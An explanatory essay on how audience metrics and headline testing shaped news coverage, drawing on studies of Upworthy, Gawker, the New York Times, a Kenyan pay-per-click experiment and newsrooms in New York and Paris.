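In 2023 a researcher noticed that some of the archived tests had shown their headlines unequal numbers of times, which should rarely happen with random assignment. Matias (2024) thinks the most likely cause was a cache, a service that stores copies of web pages to handle heavy traffic. Between 25 June 2013 and 10 January 2014, the cache probably stored a page with one headline and served it to everyone until the copy expired, then did the same with the next headline. Lunchtime readers might have seen one headline and evening readers another, so the test may have partly compared times of day.

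The fault may have affected 22 percent of the tests, and the archive's team now advises against using those tests for research on cause and effect. The team also alerted seven research groups that had published such work. The groups repeated their analyses without the suspect tests, and no finding changed materially. The results on negative words were nearly identical.

This supports the general patterns, although Matias concedes that a finding from more than 25,000 experiments would be hard to overturn with a few thousand. Upworthy's editors were more vulnerable to error because they chose each headline from a single test. For half a year, some of their headlines may have won because of the hour when readers saw them.

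### Negative headlines on other sites

Results from one viral site may not apply to a national newspaper. *Rethinking the Negativity Bias Online*, a preprint, covers more than 150,000 headline tests on 398 news platforms around the world. Negative wording had no average effect on engagement, but its effect differed greatly between platforms. Some results lie more than 60 standard deviations from what the study's statistical models predicted, so a few unusual sites may account for much of that variation.

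The researchers also ran five experiments with 8,369 people to find out why platforms differed. In some, participants imagined looking for trustworthy news or for something entertaining, or said which they usually preferred. They then rated how likely they were to read various stories. One headline reported that Congress had passed a budget in a close vote, while a harsher version claimed that Congress "Reeks of Chaos and Contempt". People seeking credible news tended to see negative language as manipulative, which made them less willing to read the story. The same language could make a story more appealing to people seeking enjoyment.

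The experiments measured stated intentions rather than clicks, and the field data did not record what each site's readers wanted. The experiments therefore offer a plausible explanation for the differences between platforms but do not prove it.

The finding is compatible with the Upworthy result. If negative words raised clicks by 2.3 percent on half of all sites and lowered them by 2.3 percent on the other half, the average effect would be zero, but the Upworthy estimate would still be correct for Upworthy. Its readers may have come mainly for enjoyment, although no one surveyed them about this. The studies also measured different things. Robertson and colleagues counted negative words, whereas the later study distinguished negative tone from negative emotion.

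*Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* (2024) examined 95,282 articles from four American and British news sites and found that social media users were 1.91 times more likely to share links to negative articles. The size of the effect varied by site and platform. The study is correlational, so negative articles may also have differed in other ways, such as the importance of the events they covered.

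An editor should therefore be wary of adopting a rule such as "negativity sells" from another publication, because click tests could favour opposite kinds of headline in different newsrooms. Where readers want reliable facts, the restrained headline that a cautious editor would have chosen may well get the most clicks.

### How testing changed editors' habits

In 2018, Hagar and Diakopoulos interviewed nine newsroom staff and one software vendor about headline testing. Everyone wanted more traffic, but they also expected testing to produce better headlines by their own professional standards. Newsrooms had used tests to learn or confirm rules such as naming important people, including numbers and starting explanatory headlines with "how" or "why". Once they knew these rules, they had less reason to test, and several were cutting back. One interviewee reserved tests for lasting questions,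 such as how long a headline should be. Another used the results to train junior writers to find a stronger angle before starting a story.

Testing also changed who won arguments. The people running the tests, whom the researchers call "optimizers", usually worked in audience or social media roles and had traditionally deferred to editors, but now they could point to the data. One said, for example, that a story about puppies and babies should have a puppy photo because readers click on puppies more, and called the data an "objective third party". The data is an objective measure of what people click, but using it to settle arguments assumes that clicks are the right basis for the decision.

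Newsrooms set some limits:

- Editors could veto a headline that was inaccurate or missed the point of the story.
- In almost every case, reporters and editors wrote the versions together, or editors at least had a say.
- Staff often decided whether to adopt the winner, although two newsrooms let the software do so automatically.

Traffic set another limit. Some smaller sites had stopped testing because they could not get meaningful results.

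These safeguards leave gaps. Eight of the ten interviewees disliked clickbait, but they mostly treated it as a past fashion and seldom considered whether testing might reward it. Only one described a conflict, saying that some reporters at their organisation had admitted to writing clickbait headlines on purpose because winning a test boosted their stories in the site's feed. Vetoing inaccurate headlines also does little to control what headlines emphasise. Interviewees regarded every version in a test as a fair account of the story, and gave no special thought to which framings the tests would favour. The researchers mostly heard from people who ran the tests, so reporters who resented the tests might have described them differently.

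The newsrooms' rules did not contradict one another, so testing may make headlines more alike. Ottaviani, Nickl and colleagues found this effect in a preliminary simulation based on Upworthy data (*How A/B testing changes the dynamics of information spreading*, 2021). Nickl, Moussaïd and Lorenz-Spreen then tracked about 40 million real headlines over two decades (*The evolution of online news headlines*, 2025). News headlines grew closer to Upworthy's style on most measured features, according to the Max Planck Society's *Online headlines shift from concise to click-worthy*. Testing may have contributed, but publishers were also adapting to social media and search engines over the same period, and the trend alone does not show how much each contributed.

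### What a click test cannot detect

A click test records only whether the reader opens the story, so a headline that promises too much gets full credit for clicks from people who leave disappointed. Mao and colleagues suggest giving less credit to a click if the reader leaves quickly. This would penalise the most blatant clickbait, although reading time is also an imperfect measure of value.

Lost trust is harder to detect because trust erodes over many stories, while each test randomizes readers for only one. Readers in both groups have already seen the winning headlines from dozens of earlier tests. If those headlines have made them more suspicious of the site, both of today's headlines may get fewer clicks, and comparing them may not reveal the loss of trust. To detect it, a site could show a random group of readers only untested headlines for several months and compare how often they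 and other readers return.

There are some reasons to expect such damage. *The Paradox of Negative News* argues that negative news attracts people at first but that repeated exposure may lead them to avoid it. *When AI Rewrites the News* (2026), an experiment with about 180 Americans, found that extreme sentiment made articles seem less trustworthy, though it tested whole articles rather than headlines. At Upworthy, later stories had lower click-through rates than early ones. Robertson and colleagues infer that the site's style worked best while it was new, but a gradual loss of trust would have produced much the same pattern.

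Clicks also provide no information about people who read only the headline. The New York Post was choosing between a headline that asked whether pornography is harmful and one that stated it does something to the brain, and the two could leave these readers with different beliefs. Framing can also affect memory. In experiments with environmental news, the Sinclair Lab found that headlines emphasising crisis increased sharing and donations the most but impaired memory for peripheral details, while headlines emphasising opportunity improved memory for the news.

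Upworthy's average click-through rate was 1.39 percent, so more than 98 of every 100 displays ended without a click. Some of the people who didn't click had scrolled past without reading, but the rest saw only the headline. If disparaging an out-group in a headline raises clicks by 14 percent, the rate rises to about 1.6 percent. The site counts the extra clicks as a success, but most people who see the insult never open the article, which might have qualified it.

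## Did audience data change which stories were covered and promoted?

A headline test changes how a story looks after someone has decided to run it. Editors also use audience data in deciding what to run and promote. Lamot (2021), in *Metrics for News*, a dissertation on Belgian newsrooms, includes a study with Steve Paulussen that identified six uses of analytics:

- placement, or where a story sits on the site and for how long;
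- packaging, which covers headlines, pictures and format;
- planning, such as ordering more stories on a topic that is doing well;
- imitation, or copying stories that have drawn readers elsewhere;
- evaluating how stories and their writers performed;
- picturing the audience, meaning the general idea editors form of their readers.

Placement, planning and imitation directly affect which stories readers see, and evaluation can have the same effect more slowly. When Lamot was an intern at a Flemish broadsheet, a sub-editor praised a technically difficult piece, then came back later that day, just as pleased, to say it was among the five most read. An intern who hears that may well pitch something similar.

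Much of the research on these uses relies on interviews and surveys. One journalist at the Finnish financial daily Taloussanomat said that when visitor numbers were low, the news desk would publish something like a story about David Beckham's underwear, according to WAN-IFRA. Zamith (2016), in *On Metrics-Driven Homepages*, points out that journalists may overstate or understate how much they use metrics because the subject is sensitive in their profession. To find out how often clicks change decisions, a smaller group of researchers has compared traffic with what news sites published.

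### Placement on the homepage

In an early study published in 2014, Lee, Lewis and Powers used two weeks of data from three New York news sites to test whether a story's clicks predicted its later position on the page, and whether its position predicted its later clicks. Clicks predicted later placement, more strongly as the day went on, but placement had no overall effect on later clicks. The second result is odd, because position clearly affects clicks when experimenters shuffle stories at random. Perhaps readers respond to a new position within minutes, too fast for a time-lagged comparison to detect.

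Clicks had a small effect on placement. Zamith reports that the effect was positive at one site, negative at another and absent at the third. Overall, a story that rose one rank in popularity later lost 0.15 of a rank in prominence.

Zamith's own study covered 14 of the 50 largest newspaper organisations in the United States, including the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal. For two months in late 2014, software saved their homepages every 15 minutes. Zamith compared the stories in the five most prominent spots with the top five on each site's public most-viewed list. At the median site, only 34 percent of prominent stories ever made the list, and 22 percent made it before they left the prominent spots. The list could not have affected the placement of the other 78 percent. But an editor with a dashboard can see that a story is doing well before it reaches the top five, so audience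 data could probably have influenced the placement of somewhat more stories than these figures suggest.

At eight sites, at least a fifth of prominent stories became popular early enough that their popularity could have affected their placement. Zamith estimated how likely stories at these sites were to lose their prominent spots within the next 15 minutes. At seven of the sites, the risk was lower for popular stories than for others, by between 22 percent at the Washington Post and 62 percent at New Jersey's Star-Ledger. At the eighth, the Milwaukee Journal Sentinel, it was 21 percent higher.

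Popular stories did not generally move up the page, though. At four of the eight sites, a story that climbed the most-viewed list tended to be slightly less prominent an hour later. The largest effect was at Cleveland's Plain Dealer, where each place gained on the list moved a story down the homepage by 0.27 of a place, so climbing from fifth to first would have moved it down about one place. Three sites showed no significant effect, and the Wall Street Journal showed one small rise.

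Editors could produce both patterns by keeping a popular story on the page but moving it down to make room for a new one. This would make sense if regular visitors had already seen the popular story.

Bright and Nicholls (2014) found a similar pattern in a month of data from five British news organisations. According to Zamith, stories on a most-read list had a 26 percent lower risk of being removed from the homepage, on average. If that risk is constant over a story's life, a listed story stays up about a third longer, or eight hours instead of six. The effect was about the same for hard news (politics, economics and other public affairs) and soft news (entertainment, celebrity and lifestyle). It was larger at the quality papers than at the tabloids, which is surprising if tabloids are expected to chase clicks more.

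All these results are correlations. A story about a plane crash attracts a lot of clicks and stays on the homepage for hours, but it would have stayed there even if the editor had never seen a traffic figure. Researchers can use statistical models to compare popular stories with unpopular ones, but they can't easily measure how important an editor thought each story was.

### Ranking headlines with and without traffic data

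An experiment can deal with this problem by giving journalists the same headline with different traffic figures. Lamot and Peter Van Aelst used this method in *Beaten by Chartbeat?*, asking 136 political journalists in Flanders in 2018 to imagine that they ran their outlet's website and to rank five headlines for the homepage.

Four of the headlines were always the same. The fifth was about either youth unemployment or a popular television show, and the news was either good or bad. Some participants saw a copy of Chartbeat's homepage display with the fifth story's traffic rising, and others saw a copy with it falling. A control group saw no traffic data.

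A headline scored 5 if a journalist put it at the top and 1 if they put it at the bottom. The test headline averaged 3.00 with rising traffic, 2.67 with no data and 2.46 with falling traffic. The difference between rising and falling traffic was about half a place.

Nearly all of this came from the television story, which averaged 2.52 with rising traffic, 1.64 with no data and 1.38 with falling traffic. The unemployment story's average barely changed. The subject of the headline also had a much larger effect than the traffic data, with effect sizes of 0.33 and 0.06 respectively. Lamot and Van Aelst suggest that journalists are confident about the value of hard news and look to the audience when they are less sure, as they often are with soft news. Journalists with decades of experience responded to the traffic data in the same way as newcomers.

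The experiment shows that traffic data can change a ranking, but it is weak evidence for the difference between hard and soft news. There were only about 11 journalists for each of the 12 combinations of subject, tone and traffic. The difference was barely statistically significant, and it was no longer significant once the analysis allowed for the journalists' experience and their exposure to metrics. The experiment also used only one topic for each kind of news. Youth unemployment may be such an obvious lead that no traffic figure would have changed its ranking, whereas the ranking of a dispute over a planning application might have been easier to change. Most of the participants were reporters, and their choices did not affect a real site.

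### Follow-up stories

A newsroom sees a story's traffic only after publishing it, so traffic may influence follow-up coverage more than the choice of the original story. Zamith reports that Welbers and colleagues (2016) studied five Dutch newspapers and found that stories on the most-viewed list were more likely to get follow-up coverage on three of the five sites. Here too, the importance of the event could explain both the clicks and the follow-ups.

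Sen and Yildirim (2015) found a way to separate the effect of clicks from the effect of a story's importance in *Clicks and Editorial Decisions*, using data from a large Indian newspaper. They used rain and ordinary power cuts, which change how many people read a story but not how much coverage it deserves. People stay indoors and go online more when it rains, and fewer can get online during a power cut. If a story that breaks on a wet day gets more follow-up coverage than a similar story on a dry day, the extra clicks are a likely reason.

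In its simplest form, the calculation divides one difference by another:

extra days of coverage per click = extra days of coverage on wet days ÷ extra clicks on wet days

Suppose stories that break on wet days get 140 more clicks and 0.6 more days of coverage (these figures are invented). Each click would then add about 0.0043 days of coverage, so 700 clicks would add three days.

Yildirim told Knowledge at Wharton that the researchers also estimated from the real data that about 700 clicks led to three more days of coverage, with about three more articles. The effect appeared only in hard news, such as politics and business, and was not significant for entertainment or sport. Yildirim concluded that readers needn't worry about traffic data filling newspapers with cat pictures, but was more concerned that stories that matter to minorities might get less coverage because large groups produce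 most of the clicks.

This is better evidence of cause than the homepage studies provide, but it assumes that rain and power cuts affect the length of coverage only through clicks. Heavy rain can cause floods, which newspapers cover for days and which would probably count as hard news. Using ordinary power cuts helps, since a major blackout would itself be a story. Seven hundred clicks also seem few to produce three days of coverage at a large newspaper, so I would want to see the result repeated elsewhere before relying on the size of the effect.

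Other studies have looked at social media instead of a site's own traffic. Cagé, Hervé and Mazoyer (2022) found that stories with more coverage on social media later got more coverage in the mainstream news, even after allowing for how newsworthy they were. The link was stronger at outlets that relied more on advertising, according to *News Consumption in the Digital Age* (Capozza, Haaland and colleagues, 2026).

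### What newsrooms post on Facebook

Mukerjee, Yang and Peng (2023), in *Metrics in action*, sorted 2.23 million Facebook posts by topic. The posts were published from 2015 to 2019 by 29 news outlets with American audiences. They then tested whether topics that drew more likes, shares and other reactions appeared more often in later posts. Overall, these topics did appear more often, but outlets differed widely. A handful of right-wing outlets responded more than the others, and did so in their coverage of partisan politics, not entertainment.

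The researchers controlled for several other influences, including some measures of news value, but an election campaign can still increase both reactions and coverage. The data also cover only what outlets posted on Facebook, and an outlet can post more about immigration without writing more about it.

Lamot compared what five leading Belgian outlets published on their websites with what they posted on Facebook, using 10,579 items from four weeks and the outlets' own traffic data. According to Mukerjee and colleagues' summary of the findings, soft topics such as lifestyle and travel generally drew more views on Facebook than politics or social affairs, and outlets were more likely to publish soft stories there than on their websites. People who got their news from Facebook therefore saw a softer selection than the newsrooms had produced. Four weeks of data can't establish that metrics caused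 this, because social media editors may have thought that light stories suited Facebook.

### Two local newspapers

Arenberg and Lowrey studied decisions made before a story exists. They compared two daily papers in southeastern US cities of 50,000 to 55,000 people and gave them pseudonyms. The "Heavy Metrics Herald" used audience data freely in planning and judging its work, while the "Light Metrics Ledger" treated it as secondary. The researchers observed the newsrooms for five weekdays in the summer of 2016. They also surveyed and interviewed staff and analysed what the papers published.

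Herald managers asked for follow-ups to popular stories, ordered fewer after disappointing ones, and gave less attention to some beats (the subjects or institutions a reporter covers regularly). One Herald journalist said of the Chamber of Commerce that if people weren't following it, "in a year or two we won't cover them." Civic and public issues made up 25.5 percent of the Herald's stories and 33.3 percent of the Ledger's, according to Journalist's Resource. Herald staff stories averaged 1.49 sources, compared with 2.23 at the Ledger.

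The staff's survey answers were less clear-cut. Only five Herald journalists denied being reluctant to pursue stories they expected to get little traffic, compared with 12 at the Ledger. Yet 12 of the Herald's 15 respondents said that low expected traffic wouldn't stop them from pursuing a story that could benefit their community. They may have made exceptions for stories they considered important, or given the answer expected of a journalist.

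A comparison of two papers over one week can't isolate the effect of metrics. The Herald belonged to a large national chain and the Ledger to a small family-owned one, although the researchers found no evidence that ownership explained the differences. The Ledger also required at least two sources for print stories, which accounts for some of the gap in sourcing. Herald staff produced more content, so the papers may have differed less in the number of civic stories than in the percentage of their stories that were civic. The observations and interviews are more persuasive than the percentages because they show people dropping subjects and giving low readership as the reason.

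### Paying Kenyan writers by the click

The strongest evidence on choice of subject comes from a field experiment at a Kenyan news site, reported in *Incentivizing Engagement* (Balbuzanov, Gars and colleagues, 2025). The site aimed to provide local news and encourage civic participation, but relied on advertising. Its freelance writers chose their own subjects and normally earned 100 Kenyan shillings, a little under a dollar, for each article that passed a basic editorial check.

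For five months from September 2017, the site kept 72 writers on this contract and moved another 74, chosen at random, to payment by page view. Another 71 could choose between the two. Under the new contract, an article with fewer than 400 views earned nothing, one with 800 earned the old fee of 100 shillings, and one with 5,000 earned about 150. The site had set the rates so that average earnings would stay the same if writers changed nothing, but going by past traffic, 27 percent of articles would have earned nothing.

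Writers on the new contract published 74 percent fewer articles than the control group, but their total daily views were 107 percent higher. Their articles each drew about 3,900 more views than the control group's average of 1,320. The writers earned 49 percent less overall. Output fell most among those who had described themselves as risk-averse.

The subjects also changed, with the share of articles about politics rising by 33 percentage points, from a control group average of 35 percent, and the share of national stories rising by 19 points, from 38 percent. The articles became more negative in tone. Writers reported spending about eight minutes longer on each piece, a quarter more than before. Editors who didn't know which contract a writer was on rated the articles no higher for accuracy, depth, impartiality and style, so the extra effort seems to have gone into attracting readers.

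The shares alone do not show how much the fall in output mattered. Using the averages above, a control writer would publish about 62 articles in 100 days, roughly 38 of them local and 22 political. A writer paid by the click would publish about 16, with 7 local and 11 political. Some articles are counted as both. Political coverage therefore made up a larger share of the work even though the number of political articles halved. Local articles fell by about four-fifths, mostly because writers submitted less of everything.

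The timing probably enlarged the shift to politics. Kenya held a presidential election in August 2017, the Supreme Court annulled it, and a new vote followed in October. Traffic gains were largest in the first three months. Control writers also wrote less about politics during the experiment, possibly because the writers paid by the click had already covered the same stories and editors often rejected duplicates. This widened the gap between the groups. If the site had paid everyone by the click, all the writers would have competed for the same political stories, and total traffic might not have doubled.

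An earlier draft, *Media and motivation* (Balbuzanov, Gars and Tjernström, 2019), reported that output fell by 40 percent and views rose by 120 percent. The direction of the results is therefore more certain than their exact size.

All the writers could see their articles' view counts, so the experiment tested the effect of pay rather than information. Its results apply most directly to outlets that pay by traffic, as Gawker and Forbes have done, and less to salaried reporters who can see traffic data. They may also apply to people who earn money from videos or posts on large platforms and who, like the writers in the experiment, choose their own subjects with little editing.

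Two other experiments suggest that such incentives affect how people write as well as what they write about. According to Capozza and colleagues, Berger (2026) found that German journalists wrote more negative and emotional headlines when they were paid for attracting attention. Serra-Garcia (2026) found that American freelancers with similar incentives wrote summaries of scientific studies that drew more clicks and were less informative.

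### Stories that nobody wrote

Mr. Gates kept the dispatches he rejected, so White could count them. Newsrooms have no such record of stories that reporters never pitched because they expected few readers. Homepage studies can detect editors reacting to clicks, but they miss decisions based on the clicks editors expect. For example, an editor who learned years ago that council meetings draw little traffic may not send a reporter to the next one, whatever the current figures are. The studies could therefore underestimate the influence of metrics, particularly in newsrooms where editors already know which subjects draw few readers.

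Researchers could look for such losses by comparing coverage over many years. The Tow Center's *Questions for Future Research* suggests testing whether general-interest publications run more pop culture and less politics than they used to, but notes that any change would be hard to attribute to metrics. One difficulty is that newspapers lost much of their income during the same period. Capozza and colleagues report that as the classified advertising site Craigslist spread across the United States, the local papers that depended most on classified ads cut staff and covered local politics less. These papers had a reason to make the cuts whether or not they tracked clicks. In Norway, by contrast, local papers that lost revenue as broadband spread published a smaller share of tabloid content and more of the serious news that other sites were unlikely to duplicate.

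The measured effects of audience data on story placement are modest and vary between sites. Only the Flemish ranking exercise rules out the possibility that the importance of the news explains them. The Indian study provides causal evidence of a large effect on follow-ups, but it covered only one newspaper. The Dutch and Facebook findings are correlational, and so are the differences between the Herald and the Ledger. The large changes in output and subject matter in the Kenyan experiment came from pay.

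The studies also disagree about which kind of news benefits. Traffic helped soft news in the Flemish experiment and hard news in India, while on British homepages its effect did not differ between the two. In Kenya and at some right-wing American outlets, the incentive to attract readers led to more political coverage. These findings give little support to the common fear that metrics inevitably replace public affairs with celebrity gossip. But more political coverage isn't necessarily better if it is partisan or displaces local reporting.

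The direction of the effect may also depend on which metric a newsroom follows. Martin, Vasserman and Pfiffer (2026) used nearly random differences in when readers hit a paywall to find out which articles persuaded them to subscribe. Capozza and colleagues report that readers were willing to pay for reporting on subjects such as local politics and public health, and that engagement data severely underestimated the demand for investigative journalism. A newsroom that planned its coverage by subscriptions might therefore keep covering council meetings that it would have dropped if it had followed page views.

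## Why did similar metrics have different effects in different newsrooms?

In 2014 The New York Times and Gawker Media, a network of irreverent blogs, both subscribed to Chartbeat's dashboard. Gawker put its traffic figures on the office wall and used them in deciding raises, while the Times kept most reporters from seeing theirs. *The Traffic Factories* (Petre, 2015) describes fieldwork at Chartbeat, Gawker and the Times between 2011 and 2015. It suggests that a metric's effect depends on who sees it, what rewards are tied to it and who may overrule it.

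The evidence is stronger for some companies than for others. Petre watched meetings and client training at Chartbeat for several months. At Gawker she did 30 interviews with staff and spent five days following the online chats of two blogs. She couldn't observe the Times newsroom, so her account of it is based on 23 interviews.

### Traffic and pay at Gawker

A screen called the Big Board showed the posts with the most traffic across all of Gawker's blogs. Another screen ranked writers by how many unique visitors (roughly, separate people) they had attracted in the past 30 days, with a green arrow for writers who were rising and a red arrow for those who were falling.

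Each blog had a monthly target for unique visitors, based on its recent traffic and a growth rate that was the same for every blog. A blog that beat its target received a bonus, which its chief editor divided among the staff. The bonus was the same percentage of the blog's monthly budget as the percentage by which it beat the target, up to 20 percent. Because targets were based on past traffic, a good month raised later targets. If the required growth were 5 percent a month (an invented figure), a blog that exactly met every target would have about 80 percent more visitors after a year.

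Gawker also calculated each writer's "eCPM", the salary it paid per 1,000 unique visitors to their posts. Writers had to keep the figure at or below $20, and those who exceeded it for long risked dismissal. So a writer earning $5,000 a month needed 250,000 visitors a month. To get a raise, writers had to show sustained traffic growth of roughly the same proportion.

Writers repeated what had worked, such as "unhinged" letters from brides and sorority members, and they posted often. Because hits were hard to predict, one writer compared posting to buying lottery tickets. Chief editors still liked long, carefully reported pieces, but one said that after such a piece drew only 10,000 visitors, the team had to think about how to make up the traffic.

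In the Kenyan experiment, by contrast, writers paid by the click published far fewer articles. The pay schemes probably explain the difference. A Kenyan freelancer earned nothing for an article with few views, whereas a salaried Gawker writer lost only the time spent on a failed post and might get lucky with the next.

The rankings also led Gawker's sites to compete with each other more than with outside rivals. Staff at Jezebel, the feminist site, wanted to beat Deadspin, the sports site, but cared little about the traffic of other women's sites, which they mostly couldn't see. A writer at the gaming site asked why it shouldn't grow as fast as sites about politics or celebrities.

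Many writers found this stressful, but they also told Petre that Gawker gave them unusual freedom, and some returned after leaving for more traditional employers. Writers who faced daily abuse from commenters took high traffic as reassurance that they were good at their jobs. Petre points out that people who hated such a system would probably not have applied or stayed, so these writers' accounts are weak evidence of how other journalists would have coped.

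### Why Gawker struggled to change its goal

Nick Denton, Gawker's founder, wanted writers to talk to readers in the comments and hoped those readers would supply tips and help develop stories. Management told writers to join the discussion on at least 80 percent of their posts. Some writers said they could meet the target by replying "great point!" or something equally empty. This is a small example of Goodhart's law, since management could learn little about the quality of the conversation by counting replies once writers had a quota to fill.

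Gawker then added a bonus for good participation. It had no clear way to calculate the bonus, so staff questioned its fairness. The bonus could reach only 2 percent of a blog's monthly budget, a tenth of the limit for the traffic bonus, and many employees concluded that traffic was still the real priority. Time spent on comments also meant fewer posts. Many writers loathed the commenters, and women and people of colour sometimes received threats, so metrics were not the only obstacle.

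In early 2015 Denton announced that Gawker would take down its traffic chart and that a group of senior editors, nicknamed the Politburo, would award bonuses for good work. Some chief editors doubted the group could judge subjects it didn't know well. The group's leader, Tommy Craggs, replied that Facebook had in effect decided their bonuses the year before, and asked whether they trusted Facebook more, as he suspected some did. Petre was cautious about the change because in 2012 Denton had promised to care less about traffic, and the company had later installed the ranking of writers.

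### A dashboard designed to please

Chartbeat needed journalists to like its product, but many of them were hostile to metrics. One Chartbeat employee told Petre that what mattered about a number was "the feeling that the number produces". Staff softened bad news in meetings with clients and discussed how the dashboard could help newsrooms celebrate good news.

Each client paid for a maximum number of simultaneous visitors, and the dial showing current visitors stuck at that limit when a site passed it. Clients liked not knowing how far past the limit they were. One client with a limit of about 2,000 said that her team would then imagine 2,450 or even 5,150 people on the site (Petre altered the figures for confidentiality). The stuck dial also encouraged clients to buy a higher limit, but employees valued the excitement it caused even when nobody upgraded.

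Chartbeat deliberately gave no advice on which stories to promote, though a competitor, Visual Revenue, did. In 2013 an editor at The Sun, a British tabloid, told a conference that Visual Revenue had urged him to put a story about the singer Katy Perry above the election of a new Pope. He ignored the advice. Chartbeat's staff often retold the story as a warning against offending editors. The company therefore left placement decisions to editors at least partly for commercial reasons. Petre doesn't suggest that Chartbeat's measurements were inaccurate.

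### The New York Times

Editors at the Times could generally see the metrics and reporters couldn't, although web producers and staff on online-only projects had access too. One reason for restricting access was a fear that reporters would start choosing popular subjects over important ones. Editors also worried that reporters would misread the figures, be discouraged by them or use them to challenge decisions. One editor complained that reporters whose stories topped the public most-emailed list expected a place on the homepage.

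The same editor passed on flattering figures when it suited him. He might tell a reporter that 8,000 people were reading a story at nine in the morning, to persuade the reporter that the homepage mattered as well as the printed front page. When a reporter was unhappy about covering a World Series game for the paper's baseball blog instead of the newspaper, another editor asked an analyst for the blog's traffic to show the reporter that the blog had more readers. Some reporters got around the restrictions by looking over a web producer's shoulder.

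One Times editor recalled that when she was a reporter working only online, her annual review mentioned only the number of her stories that had made the printed front page. Editors chose those stories, so the count rewarded reporters for satisfying editors, while Gawker's system rewarded writers for attracting readers.

*“Traffic whoring” or simply optimizing?* (Petre, 2022) describes how Times journalists tried to separate acceptable uses of metrics from improper ones. Most approved of using metrics to decide a story's format or when to publish it, but not whether to cover it. For example, the Times usually published stories about East Asia at 9 p.m. in New York, in time for morning readers in Asia. It was less clear whether metrics should affect a story's prominence. One editor said the news desk used them to find stories that might deserve a place on the homepage, while a reporter thought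 popularity shouldn't decide how prominent a story was. Petre objects that presentation and distribution are editorial choices too. The choice of headline, for example, matters because many people read nothing else of a story.

### Control over journalists' work

In *All the News That's Fit to Click* (2021), Petre treats metrics as a way of managing labour and compares them to the stopwatches factory managers once used to time workers. She argues that dashboards borrow features of addictive games, such as instant feedback and constantly changing scores, so journalists push themselves. In a review of the book, Hua (2023) explains that this lets managers get more work out of writers without appearing to demand it.

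This argument only partly explains what happened at Gawker, because the $20 limit was an explicit demand from management. It better explains why writers kept checking Chartbeat all day when they could have seen how they stood from their monthly totals.

Metrics could also give writers some power. Gawker writers cited their traffic to get raises from sceptical bosses. They could argue over what the figures meant because this was rarely obvious. A story's traffic depends on its subject, the time of day, the competing news and how widely Facebook's algorithm spreads it. People whose interpretation prevailed gained influence, and Times editors protected their own influence by keeping the figures to themselves.

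Gawker became the first digital media company to unionise in 2015, and more than 60 American digital newsrooms have followed, according to Hua. Petre suggests that metrics made it harder for journalists to forget that their vocation was also a job. This is plausible, but job insecurity could have led them to unionise even without metrics, and a study of three companies can't separate the two causes.

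### New York and Paris

Angèle Christin, a sociologist who studies algorithms in the workplace, made a similar comparison between countries. *Metrics at Work* (Christin, 2020) follows two news sites, The Notebook in New York and LaPlace in Paris (both pseudonyms), that used the same analytics software.

Christin told Stanford News in *What this Stanford scholar learned about clickbait will surprise you* (2018) that the Paris writers were much more preoccupied with clicks than the New York writers, even though the French state subsidises news organisations heavily. The Paris writers saw traffic as a sign of their influence on public debate, while the New York writers treated it as a technical game, separate from their professional identity.

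Editors differed in the opposite direction. Editors in New York often set traffic goals, while those in Paris put less weight on the figures and sometimes described relying on them as a threat to journalistic integrity, according to The Society Pages' *Web Journalism, Metrics, and Country Context* (2018). Christin traces the contrast to the history of journalism in each country. American journalists had long worked under commercial pressure and developed professional norms that protected writers from it. French journalists had less experience of such pressure and a stronger idea of journalism as a civic and intellectual role. Writers in Paris could therefore take low traffic figures as a sign that they had failed the public as well as the advertisers.

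The two sites also had different management structures. The Notebook had clear roles and central authority, so writers could leave commercial worries to their editors. Stiglich (2021) notes in a review of the book that LaPlace had a looser hierarchy, in which journalists largely had to work out for themselves what counted as good performance. Traffic figures were one measure they could use. Within each newsroom, journalists in less prestigious sections or insecure jobs relied more on metrics to prove their worth than those in secure posts, who could more easily dismiss them.

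Comparing two sites can't separate the effect of nationality from that of management. An earlier article, *When it comes to chasing clicks, journalists say one thing* (Christin, 2014), also lists a site's size, age, finances and editorial line, and the backgrounds of its staff, as influences. Christin observed several other newsrooms and found that writers who claimed not to care about page views almost always checked whether they were in the top ten. Some who resented traffic targets occasionally wrote clickbait to raise their numbers.

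The comparison mainly concerns what people thought of the figures and how they used them. Møller Hartley (2020) points out in another review that the book leaves open whether the two attitudes produced very different journalism.

### When managers raised the stakes

The Paris writers were interested in clicks but wouldn't accept them as a measure of their work. In December 2012, under pressure from the site's new parent company, LaPlace's top editors sent staff an email called "the battle for the audience". A second email announced individual meetings about goals and an automatic monthly summary of what each journalist had published, with visitor figures. The staff replied that they wanted to help the site survive, but refused quantitative targets for their output and asked for editorial goals instead. *Making Peace with Metrics* (Christin and Petre, 2020) reports that most of the staff eventually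 left. The site had fifteen full-time journalists in 2014 and four in 2018.

Something similar happened at Deadspin after a private equity firm, Great Hill Partners, bought its parent company, G/O Media, in 2019. The new chief executive told editors he expected page views to quadruple, and management wanted Deadspin to stick to sport. Its staff had worked with traffic targets for years, and two of its editors pointed out that stories on other subjects often drew plenty of readers. One of the two resigned, and the company fired her successor for resisting the changes. The rest of the editorial staff quit within days, and traffic collapsed.

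Christin and Petre argue that journalists tolerate metrics more easily when managers connect them with professional aims, such as reaching the public or paying for investigations. They call it "overspelling" when managers make the link between traffic and money too explicit. Both conflicts fit this idea, but both also followed a change of owner. Deadspin's staff were defending their choice of subjects as well as objecting to a number, so better wording might not have persuaded them to stay.

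### Analytics built around editorial aims

In the Reuters Institute's 2016 report on newsroom data, Federica Cherubini and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen distinguished generic from editorial analytics. Generic analytics relies on standard tools and measures that almost any website could use. Editorial analytics starts from a particular newsroom's aims, informs long-term plans as well as daily decisions, and changes as the newsroom's needs change. It needs software, suitable staff and a newsroom willing to use data.

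The Guardian's Ophan is a leading example of an in-house metrics tool. Everyone on the team that built it had an editorial background. In 2016 the New York Times introduced its own tool, Stela, which it designed partly to match the look of the newspaper. But Christin and Petre observe that both tools show much the same figures as commercial dashboards, and argue that building them in-house mainly helped journalists trust the data.

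Managers who use an in-house dashboard only to rank writers by page views are still practising generic analytics. An editor with an ordinary Chartbeat subscription can practise editorial analytics by judging each story against its purpose, as The Wall Street Journal does.

Formal policies cover only part of what journalists need to know about using metrics. *Constructing audience quantification* (Zamith, Belair-Gagnon and Lewis, 2019) reports a 2018 survey of American journalists, editors and news directors. Respondents said they had received a moderate amount of training, usually from their own organisation. To learn what was acceptable, they looked mostly to colleagues, especially their superiors. They learned more by watching and hearing about other people's experiences than from their own.

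A reporter who sees the editor praise a colleague for a popular story can learn what the newsroom values without looking at a dashboard. This may be one reason Gawker's staff doubted that management really wanted conversation with readers. The survey recorded what journalists believed had influenced them, which they may have misjudged. But it covered many newsrooms, which the fieldwork in New York and Paris could not.

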